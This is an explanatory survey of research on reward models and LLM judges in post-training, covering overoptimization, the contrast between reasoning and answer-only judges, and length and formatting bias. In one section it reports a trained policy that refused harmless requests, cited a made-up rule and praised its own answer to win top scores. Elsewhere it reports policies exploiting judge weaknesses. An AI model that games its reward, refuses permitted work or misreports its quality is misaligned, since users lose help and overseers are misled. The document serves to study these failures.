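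More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes.

They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They did not expect their policies to be able to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might not hold for policies that could.

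### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues applied the same design to generative judges and short stories. Their gold evaluator, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, labeled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories. They used the labels to train judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each in an answer-only and a reasoning version. The answer-only judges learned to reproduce the gold evaluator's verdicts, and the reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward when their final verdict was right.

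Each judge then trained a policy of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by choosing between pairs of newly written stories. The judge read each pair in both orders, and the pair counted only if the two verdicts did not cancel out. Every 10 steps, for about 460 steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the gold evaluator compared them with stories from other stages and other runs. Raychev and colleagues turned these comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and 200 points means 76%.

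On the fixed test set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched training settings, the best policy trained with the answer-only judge did better than the best policy trained with the reasoning judge. The table shows the answer-only policy's lead and how often its stories should win under the gold evaluator.

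| Policy | Judge | Lead in peak Elo (95% interval) | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |

Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals account only for chance variation in the comparisons, and each setting had only one training run per judge, so repeating the experiment could give different results.

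Policies under reasoning judges also ended further below their peak, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for the other policies. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating under its own judge rose by 163 points between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell by 301. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought training was going well.

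The same reversal appeared within the training of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved seven versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge as its accuracy climbed from 59.7% to 82.3%, and used them to train policies. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version did.

Part of the explanation may be that accuracy counts every error equally, even though some errors affect training more than others. When a judge picks the wrong story, the update pushes the policy in exactly the opposite of the correct direction. The harm depends on the pair. If the two stories differ only in a character's name, the error hardly matters, but if one has a plot and the other only has ornate sentences, the policy moves toward ornate sentences. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore train very different policies. Raychev and colleagues give the mathematics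 behind this but did not have the data to check whether it explains their results.

### Larger judges, larger policies

With the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, making the answer-only judge larger continued to improve results even after the judge was larger than the policy. Peak ratings were 1488 with a 4-billion judge, 1549 with 8 billion and 1719 with 14 billion. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, as the 8-billion judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one (1507 against 1451).

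A judge smaller than the policy could still be useful. The highest rating in the comparison, 1736, went to an 8-billion-parameter policy trained by a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge. Across all 16 runs, doubling the policy's size was associated with a gain of 176 points under answer-only judges, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. Under reasoning judges, the gains were 119 points for the policy and 116 for the judge. These averages are fitted to a few runs, so they are a poor guide to the effect of another doubling.

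The kind of judge also affected whether a larger policy or a larger judge worked better. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge did better than the reverse (1645 against 1513, averaging each run's five best ratings). With reasoning judges, the larger judge was the better choice (1488 against 1402).

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge improved the 8-billion-parameter policy only until around step 130. A 4-billion-parameter policy under the same judge peaked around step 320, and the two smallest policies were still near their best when the measurements ended. A larger policy may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, although Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect of policy size, but they measured distance from the starting model instead of training steps.

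An early peak would do little harm if the developer knew when to stop, but in this experiment only the gold evaluator's ratings could show that. A stronger drift penalty is not an obvious substitute, because it can also lower the policy's best result. With an answer-only judge, reducing the penalty to a fiftieth of its highest tested value raised the policy's best gold rating from under 400 to over 1,100. Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty worked much like stopping early, which also gives up gains if it happens before the peak.

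### Were the stories better?

All these ratings depend on a gold evaluator that was trained on votes on stories written by people, not by policies. It belongs to the same model family as the judges, Alibaba's Qwen3, and gives its verdict without reasoning, as do the answer-only judges that came out ahead. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that judges revert to the preferences of the models they were trained from when they score unfamiliar text. If so, some of the answer-only judges' advantage could come from sharing the gold evaluator's preferences.

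A different and much larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compared the best stories from two of the settings. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 17 of 40 pairs (43%) where the judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 (63%) where they had 14 billion, or 42 of 80 overall. The gold ratings imply 69% and 82% for the two judge sizes. The larger model had different instructions and compared each pair only once, but its choices showed a much smaller advantage for the answer-only policy, if any.

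The stories had also become alike. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy opened with the same line. Pairwise comparison makes this hard to prevent, because a judge choosing between two stories that share an opening cannot penalize either for it. Readers would notice the repetition only if they asked for several stories.

The experiment is good evidence that a judge's test accuracy can mislead a developer choosing a judge for training, because the same gold evaluator supplied both the test labels and the final ratings. But it is weak evidence that answer-only judges lead to better writing.

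### When reasoning judges appeared to win

Seven months earlier, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored answers to a wide range of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that learned to predict those scores. The policies had 4 to 8 billion parameters.

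Every judge that scored without reasoning ended in overoptimization. Most of the policies reached a perfect 9 from their own judge while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, as in 2022, but even 14 billion parameters did not prevent it. Under reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising to the end of training. (A reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters only made the decline less severe.)

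When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold evaluator as well. In the hundred or so answers they inspected, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained by a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge consistently refused harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, cited a made-up rule to justify the refusal, and added a note praising its own answer. The researchers rewrote the gold evaluator's instructions several times to expose the trick, without success. The trick also worked on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing and ranked ahead of far more capable models such as Gemini 2.5.

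Economists would call this undertreatment, and anyone who asked for an essay and got a refusal would notice it at once. Yet the gold evaluator, which had about fifteen times as many parameters as the policy, gave the refusals top scores. Gao and colleagues thought this manipulation was beyond the models of 2022, but four years later a small model could do it.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Liu and colleagues trained their successful judges first on the gold evaluator's written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the reasoning judges failed in the same way as the other judges. The reasoning judges in the story experiment were trained only with reinforcement learning, because that experiment's gold evaluator produced no reasoning for them to copy.

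Copying the reasoning may also have passed on the gold evaluator's weaknesses. The same arguments would fool a judge that reasons like the gold evaluator, so a policy that learned to fool one could fool the other. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and the success against GPT-4.1 suggests that the weakness was not limited to one model.

Judges that reasoned longer also worked better. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43 tokens (words or pieces of words) before its verdict led to worse overoptimization than one that wrote 200, and the best results came from one that wrote nearly 1,000. Reasoning at that length uses up much of the compute that a small judge saves. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run the reasoning judge as to train the policy.

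Developers already use such judges. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a 235-billion-parameter judge discusses the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that in image generation, scores rose together with quality when the judge had to explain its scores before giving them, while plain numerical scores rose as the images got visibly worse. People can easily see flaws in a picture, so that comparison depends less on trusting another model.

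### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

Liu's experiment shows that a judge's test score can be a poor guide to how well it works in training. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement with the gold evaluator, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 86 and the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 88. Yet training with the 4-billion judge raised the gold score, while training with the 14-billion judge made it collapse.

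Test accuracy is more useful when the policy stays the same. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed policy. The models' benchmark scores predicted the quality of the answers they chose, with a correlation of 0.87. Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning. The benchmark identified the worst of them, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies. Some of the top scorers did badly because they had started from a different model than the policy. The story experiment could not have revealed this problem because all its models came from one family.

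The difference makes sense if accuracy depends on which model's answers the judge scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on answers from the policy itself and another on answers from other models. The first correctly ranked 66% of the policy's own pairs and 63% of the other models' pairs, while the second correctly ranked 59% and 76%. A public benchmark made of other models' answers would favor the second, but reward models trained on other models' answers trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization.

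Razin and colleagues also point to the spread of a reward model's scores across the policy's answers, which accuracy does not measure at all. Suppose a reward model ranks three answers correctly but scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The best answer then earns almost the same reward as the worst, which is close to the problem with equal markups. The researchers prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance in scores, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by 10.

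In their experiment, a reward model with 66% accuracy and a variance of 0.63 improved a policy faster than one with perfect rankings and a variance of 0.11. For the first couple of rounds through the training prompts, training with an imperfect reward model even worked better than training with the gold evaluator's scores. The advantage did not last, because quality stopped improving sooner and could decline. Variance cannot directly explain the story experiment, because its judges named a winner instead of giving scores.

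A judge can also choose the better answer for the wrong reason. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give the example of someone who has just frozen during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the comforting answer to the clinical one, but it does so because the comforting answer uses bullet points. This counts as a success on a test set, but in training it teaches the policy to use bullet points.

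Lai and colleagues compared two reasoning judges, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with each judge. The policy improved under the smaller judge and collapsed under the larger one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had checked the judges' reasons against reference explanations. On one benchmark, it rated the reasons unsound for 40% of the smaller judge's correct verdicts and 59% of the larger judge's.

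Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used in training, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policy. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 when a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons were also sound. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because they used only a handful of judges and had trained several of them specifically to give sound reasons.

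Rewarding a 14-billion-parameter judge only for its verdicts raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons from 40% to 47%. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges this way, and suggest that the written reasoning may have become unreliable on new kinds of stories. That would fit the finding that an earlier, less accurate version of the judge trained a better policy.

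### What relative size predicts

Among judges of the same kind, larger ones usually allow longer training before quality falls. Gao and colleagues found this for plain reward models, Raychev and colleagues for answer-only judges, and Liu and colleagues for judges without reasoning. The gain can depend on the task. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), a 32-billion-parameter reward model trained better policies than a 9-billion-parameter one on mathematics, science questions and code, but the smaller one had a clear advantage on AlignBench, a test of chat quality.

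The ratio of judge size to policy size is less informative. None of these experiments found that a judge must match the policy's size to be useful, or that a larger judge is safe. Policies improved under judges half their size and went wrong under larger ones, including a policy that collapsed under a 32-billion-parameter judge four times its size.

The amount of data behind the judge also sets a limit, whatever its size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove, for a simplified model of training, that the gain in quality can be at most

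σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the judge's training data, and p is the share of answers in that data that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data says nothing about any others. The best the policy can do is to pick the best relevant answer among those, and the maximum of many random draws grows very slowly with their number.

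If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by about 38%. Letting the policy drift further without collecting more data does not raise the ceiling, and it increases the risk of overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator and judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The formula fitted well for all three judge sizes. The simplified model ignores real judges' ability to generalize between similar answers, so the formula is more useful for showing how slowly more data helps than for predicting the gain from a particular data set.

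In the story experiment, with a 4-billion-parameter judge and an 8-billion-parameter policy, there was a case where training should have stopped at step 130 and another where it should have continued past step 450. A developer who knows only those sizes therefore cannot tell which to do.

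## Length and polish: can a judge tell what was not needed?

In text, overtreatment can be a warning about a nonexistent danger, headings on a three-sentence reply, citations for undisputed facts, or code for cases that never arise. Developers have long known that training with a reward model tends to make answers longer. Some of the many corrections they have tried worked, but others made answers less accurate, because it is much easier to count words than to know which ones a reader needed.

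### Why comparisons miss the waste

Measuring unneeded text requires knowing how much was needed. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, 2026) wrote 304 simple prompts, each with the shortest answer that would do, such as "George Orwell" for a prompt asking who wrote *1984*. They then counted the extra characters in the answers of 76 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the least excess, typically 23 characters. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, ranked ninth with 87.

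When asked for the largest planet, several models added Jupiter's diameter and mass. When asked for one line of code, many added headings, explanations or a second copy of the code. The median excess on these coding prompts was 154 characters for GPT-5.1 Codex but less than 2 for Grok 4 Fast, so a capable model does not have to pad.

This method works because the prompts leave little doubt about what the reader needs. Borisov and colleagues revised or removed any prompt if reviewers disagreed about its shortest sufficient answer. Reviewers would probably disagree about most requests for advice, analysis or software.

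Ordinary preference data contains no such reference answer. Suppose one answer only corrects the file name that stopped the nightly job, and another also adds a retry mechanism. The job runs either way, just as a tooth still works after an unneeded filling. A labeler can see that the second answer is longer but can't tell whether the extra code will be useful, and the padded answer may look like the safer choice.

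Longer answers are also often better, which makes the waste harder to find. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA, a government website where users compare two anonymous models. They estimated how the odds of winning changed with length, formatting and vocabulary, controlling for which model wrote each answer. A length advantage of one standard deviation was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 52%. For bold text, the increase in odds was 11.0%.

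Among answers shorter than the median, extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of being preferred, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. We would expect this if short answers often leave something out. But even among long answers, voters on average did not penalize further length, so a reward model trained on their votes would not learn to discourage it.

Voters may like polish for its own sake, or better models may also format their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Adjusting the ranking for formatting did not bring it closer to any of seven capability benchmarks, and if anything moved it slightly further away. The association between bold text and winning fell from 15.8% to 3.1% in conversations of several turns. People may rely less on appearance once they have read more, although those who continue a conversation may also differ from those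 who stop.

### How much of the early gains came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on three kinds of data, sorted the answers into groups of similar length, and compared rewards within each group before and after training. Any gain within a group could not come from a shift toward longer answers.

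| Data | Average length before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from web sources | 100 to 230 tokens | 2% |
| Conversations | 59 to 94 tokens | 27% |
| Technical questions | 203 to 257 tokens | 53% |

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length. Language models acting as annotators preferred the resulting policy to the untrained one 56%, 64% and 59% of the time, in the order of the table, compared with 58%, 63% and 58% for policies trained with the real reward models. These annotators may have favored length themselves, but that cannot fully explain the result. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the untrained policy won only 48% of comparisons on the web questions and 52% on the conversations, even though the answers chosen for the conversations were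 longer than those from the length-trained policy. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

Judges on public leaderboards had the same weakness. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test with 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that one model's win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

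Dubois and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, and then set the length difference to zero. The same model's win rates now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. They also had to guard against the opposite trick, in which a developer cuts off the answers on which a model did badly so that the formula attributes the losses to length instead of quality.

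### Length and style bias in recent judges

Some recent reward models have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a padded version of the correct one of nearly 480. A judge that scores only correctness should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

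The oldest of the five models did no better than chance on the ordinary answers but usually chose the padded correct answer over the incorrect one, which suggests that it mostly rewarded length. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to reduce length bias, chose the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was padded.

Other tests still find that reward models strongly favor length and formatting. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected comparisons in which people had rejected the answer with more elaborate style. Five reward models chose the same answer as the people only 33% of the time on average, ranging from 20% to 51%. The same models averaged 53% on the hard part of a benchmark called RM-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. A language model rewrites each RM-Bench answer in plainer styles, and in the hard pairs the correct answer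 is always the shorter or plainer one (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026).

A smaller judge is not necessarily more biased toward length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, measured how much more strongly judges favored longer answers than people did. The difference was 9.9 points for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 11.3 for GPT-4o mini, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favored length slightly less than people did. But a judge with low bias can still be a poor judge. When the researchers left out three judges with low validity, the average bias rose from 4.7 to 6.5 points.

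Very little bad data is enough to create such a bias. In an experiment in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), about 2% of the training pairs contained two versions of the same answer, with a label that wrongly favored the one in bold or in list form. The resulting reward model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. When two answers have the same content, only their formatting can explain the preference. Filtering out the suspect pairs reduced the bias but also made the reward model less accurate on a general benchmark.

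Reward models' preference for more text does not extend to caveats. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, and the reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. A judge can therefore reward unnecessary explanation and still penalize a useful admission of doubt.

Judges may also reward unnecessary reasoning. Borisov and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chiang and Lee, who gave models arithmetic questions that already contained the answer. The models often calculated anyway and sometimes made errors. GPT-4, as the judge, tended to prefer the long answer even when only the short one was right.

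### What a judge can count

Length and formatting are search qualities, and a short program can measure them without a reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. *SteerRM* (2026) found that reward models have early-layer components that respond to bold markers in all sorts of text, and that similar components appear across models.

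Repetition is almost as easy to measure. Zilinskas and colleagues calculated the share of distinct words in a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on an answer's total length. More varied vocabulary went with 16.8% higher odds of winning, a larger increase than for length or bold text. The measure can detect an answer that keeps using the same words, but technical terms and names also raise it.

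A harder test is whether you can cut a passage from an answer without losing information. Borisov and colleagues describe a measure by Ghafari and colleagues that has a language model shorten an answer, then checks whether the meaning is the same. This can find a paragraph that repeats an earlier one. But a warning about data loss is new information, so the shortened answer has to keep it even if this reader was never at risk of losing data.

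A judge would have to know what the reader already knows and what could go wrong to decide whether the reader needed the warning. Sometimes the prompt includes this information, as when a user writes that the database has a backup. Often it doesn't, and then even a very capable judge can only estimate. A program can count the lines added to code, but whether the nightly job needs a retry mechanism depends on how often its network fails. Similarly, a judge can count citations without knowing which claims the reader would have doubted.

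### Paying per service and paying per patient

Health systems face a similar difficulty, because they can count treatments more easily than they can check whether patients needed them. If they pay doctors a fee for each service, every extra service with a positive markup earns the doctor more. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite several studies in which doctors responded to this incentive. The share of births by caesarean section varied with how much more the operation paid than a natural birth. American doctors ordered many more MRI scans once they had bought scanners and could bill for the scans themselves.

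The main alternative to payment per service is a fixed payment per patient, which makes each additional service a cost to the doctor. Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen compared the two systems in a 2011 laboratory experiment with participants playing doctors. The participants gave too much care when paid per service and too little when paid per patient. Patients who needed little care did better under the fixed payment, while those who needed a lot did better under payment per service.

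Using a reward model that favors length is like paying a doctor for each service. A fixed reward minus a length penalty is closer to paying a fixed amount per patient, because the policy's net reward rises when it writes less. In the laboratory market of Dulleck and colleagues, a uniform price worked well because liability prevented undertreatment. A length penalty will therefore probably replace padding with omissions unless the judge notices missing content.

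Equal markup lies between these extremes and requires a penalty that exactly cancels the judge's preference for length. A single penalty cannot do this for every topic if the preference varies between them. Suppose a reward model adds 0.8 points per 100 words in medical advice and 0.2 in code. A penalty of 0.5 points per 100 words would still reward padding in medical advice and would make code too short. Real preferences do vary by topic. In the Compar:IA votes, bold text was associated with higher odds of winning, ranging from 15% higher in education to 64% higher in politics.

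### What length penalties broke

Early length penalties often failed. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted points for length, the reward stopped improving in two of their three settings. In the third setting, which used conversations, answers shrank from 94 to 72 tokens, but simulated annotators preferred them to answers from ordinary training only 44% of the time.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects more systematically. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and repeated each setting four times.

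| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated by the policy | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer states more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The policy became more confident as it became less accurate. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Multiple-choice accuracy did not fall, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the damage.

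Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged hedging because hedging takes extra words and reward models already tend to score it low. They call this reward bias substitution, because removing one bias shifts the pressure to another. Similarly, when a rule blocks only one kind of cheating, another kind replaces it.

The highest penalty was also steep, subtracting 2.7 points for 34 extra tokens, the difference in average length. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with a 2.7-point lead should win 94% of the time, so few useful additions would have raised the score enough to offset the penalty. A milder penalty might do less harm, but a developer can only find out by checking the trained policy's accuracy.

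### Correcting the reward model

Developers can try to remove the reward model's preference for length instead of penalizing long answers. Fein and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on padded and concise versions of correct answers, then removed the average difference before the model calculated its score. This reduced both the preference for padding and the penalty against it. In the oldest model, the correlation between length and score on a general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In one of the newer models that penalized padding, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected, because correcting that penalty means favoring length a little more. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, they chose correctly 62.8% of the time, compared with 62.1% before the correction.

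*BiasReducer* uses a related method to correct several preferences at once, including those for length, formatting, confidence and flattery. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small policies using one reward model before and after correction. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the policies' answers from 1 to 10.

| | Before training | Original reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B:** words | 274 | 331 | 285 |
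| quality | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.53 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B:** words | 301 | 318 | 291 |
| quality | 3.85 | 4.02 | 4.01 |

The Qwen policy wrote 57 more words per answer with the original reward model, for almost no gain in quality, but only 11 more with the corrected one, for a larger gain. The Llama policy improved equally under both but wrote shorter answers under the corrected model. These results are the best evidence here that a correction can remove padding without making answers worse, though the ratings come from a single language model.

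A correction for length bias can look successful because of how researchers measure it. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that estimates the usual score for answers of each length and subtracts it. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same prompt. In that comparison, on one set of prompts, four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had favored longer ones before. On mathematics problems, all five favored longer answers, and for one of them the accuracy of the chosen answers fell by 3.6 points.

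They also surveyed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. They prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show this, even with perfect knowledge of each answer's quality. The same correction to the same reward model can succeed with one starting policy and fail with another. They advise training at least two different policies with the corrected model, then measuring accuracy along with length, confidence and flattery.

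### Comparing answers of equal length

Another approach is to compare only answers of similar length, so that length cannot decide the result. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tested this on AlpacaEval with concise answers from GPT-4. Against the standard reference answers, which were often longer, people preferred the concise answers only 11% of the time, but the statistical length control gave them a win rate of 35%. Against references of matching length, the judge preferred the concise answers 28% of the time and people preferred them 30% of the time.

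The close agreement suggests that judges compare content more reliably when length is the same. But matching length also removes information that the 11% figure contains. People may have rejected many of the concise answers because those answers left out something useful, and the statistical control treated that as bias.

Comparing only answers of equal length during training would stop the policy from winning by writing more. It would also stop the judge from rewarding a short answer that says everything a longer one does, because the judge would never compare the two. If every answer to a prompt were twice as long as it should be, training would not push the policy to shorten them.

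## Errors and omissions that a weaker judge misses

Unlike padding, which wastes a reader's time, undertreatment leaves the problem unsolved. A weaker judge's ability to recognize wrong, shallow or incomplete answers depends partly on how much easier it is to evaluate an answer than to write one.

### Is evaluating easier than generating?

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. For many computing problems, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but finding one seems to take far longer. Chess spectators can often tell who is ahead in a game they could never have played themselves. Companies assess employees' work in a fraction of the time it takes to do.

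Leike's most quantitative example is peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, and four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Separate committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

In its strongest form, the claim is that if judging an answer takes less skill than writing it, a judge somewhat weaker than the policy can still tell better answers from worse ones. Training can use that signal even if the judge is sometimes wrong. Leike also expected AI assistants to help people evaluate answers, which would let them judge harder ones than they could alone.

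He named exceptions himself. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Evaluation may also be much harder when someone has constructed the answer to mislead, or when the evaluator has to review code without running it. One of his examples, nutritional supplements, is a typical credence good. Many lack the ingredients or benefits they promise, and buyers without a laboratory can only take them and see how they feel.

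Catching some bad answers is much easier than catching all of them. Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong answers and passes 95% of right ones. If the policy is right 80% of the time, about 3% of the accepted answers are wrong. On harder questions, where the policy is right only 5% of the time, the same judge accepts two wrong answers for every right one, and training then reinforces every accepted answer, right or wrong.

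Far more texts would convince a given judge than would convince it and also be correct. That alone doesn't show that a search for convincing texts will mostly find wrong ones, because human authors face the same imbalance and their convincing work is often right. The result also depends on how the author arrives at the text and how well the judge checks it. Most human authors are at least trying to be right, but a policy trained only on a judge's score gets the same reward for a convincing mistake as for an equally convincing correct answer.

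The computing example also doesn't show that omissions are easy to catch. A program can quickly check that a delivery route is shorter than 500 kilometers, but nobody knows a quick general way to check that no shorter route exists. Judging whether an answer left anything out is like checking that no shorter route exists.

### Grading questions that the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge can grade answers to questions that it gets wrong itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions, such as how a telephone lease affects a company's accounts, and a full solution to each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and three people marked each answer as right or wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear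 verdict, then had five of the models judge the rest.

The table shows each judge's agreement with the human markers on single answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Questions it got right: no solution given | Expert solution given | Questions it got wrong: no solution given | Expert solution given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
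| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions they had got wrong, unaided judges agreed with the markers little more than chance would predict. Those questions were probably also harder, which might have made the answers harder to grade for any judge. But agreement rose sharply once the judges had a correct solution, so what they mostly lacked was the right answer, not the ability to compare two texts. With an expert solution, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge did better than GPT-4o did without one. (The margins of error are wide, at 0.14 either way for GPT-4o's 0.16.)

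Being able to answer a question didn't make a judge reliable, since unaided agreement on those questions was only moderate. Krumdick and colleagues also tested five reward models that led a popular benchmark. Some were no better at picking the correct answer than simple formulas that count the words an answer shares with the expert's solution.

Judges have improved since then. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers from 17 sources. The table shows how often some of these judges chose the better answer, where guessing would give 50%. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on difficult questions. The last column uses hard pairs from RM-Bench.

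| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | Plain right answer against polished wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 94% | 94% | 84% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91% | 94% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81% | 88% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81% | 90% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57% | 67% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48% | 48% | 35% |

A judge with 4 billion parameters is now right about four times out of five on a benchmark where earlier judges did poorly. Below that size, accuracy quickly falls to chance. Polished wrong answers mislead some judges much more than others, and size doesn't fully explain the difference. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, chose the plain correct answer only 30% of the time.

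These scores probably overstate how useful the judges would be for training. Every JudgeBench pair contains a correct answer, but a policy's answers to a hard prompt may all be wrong.

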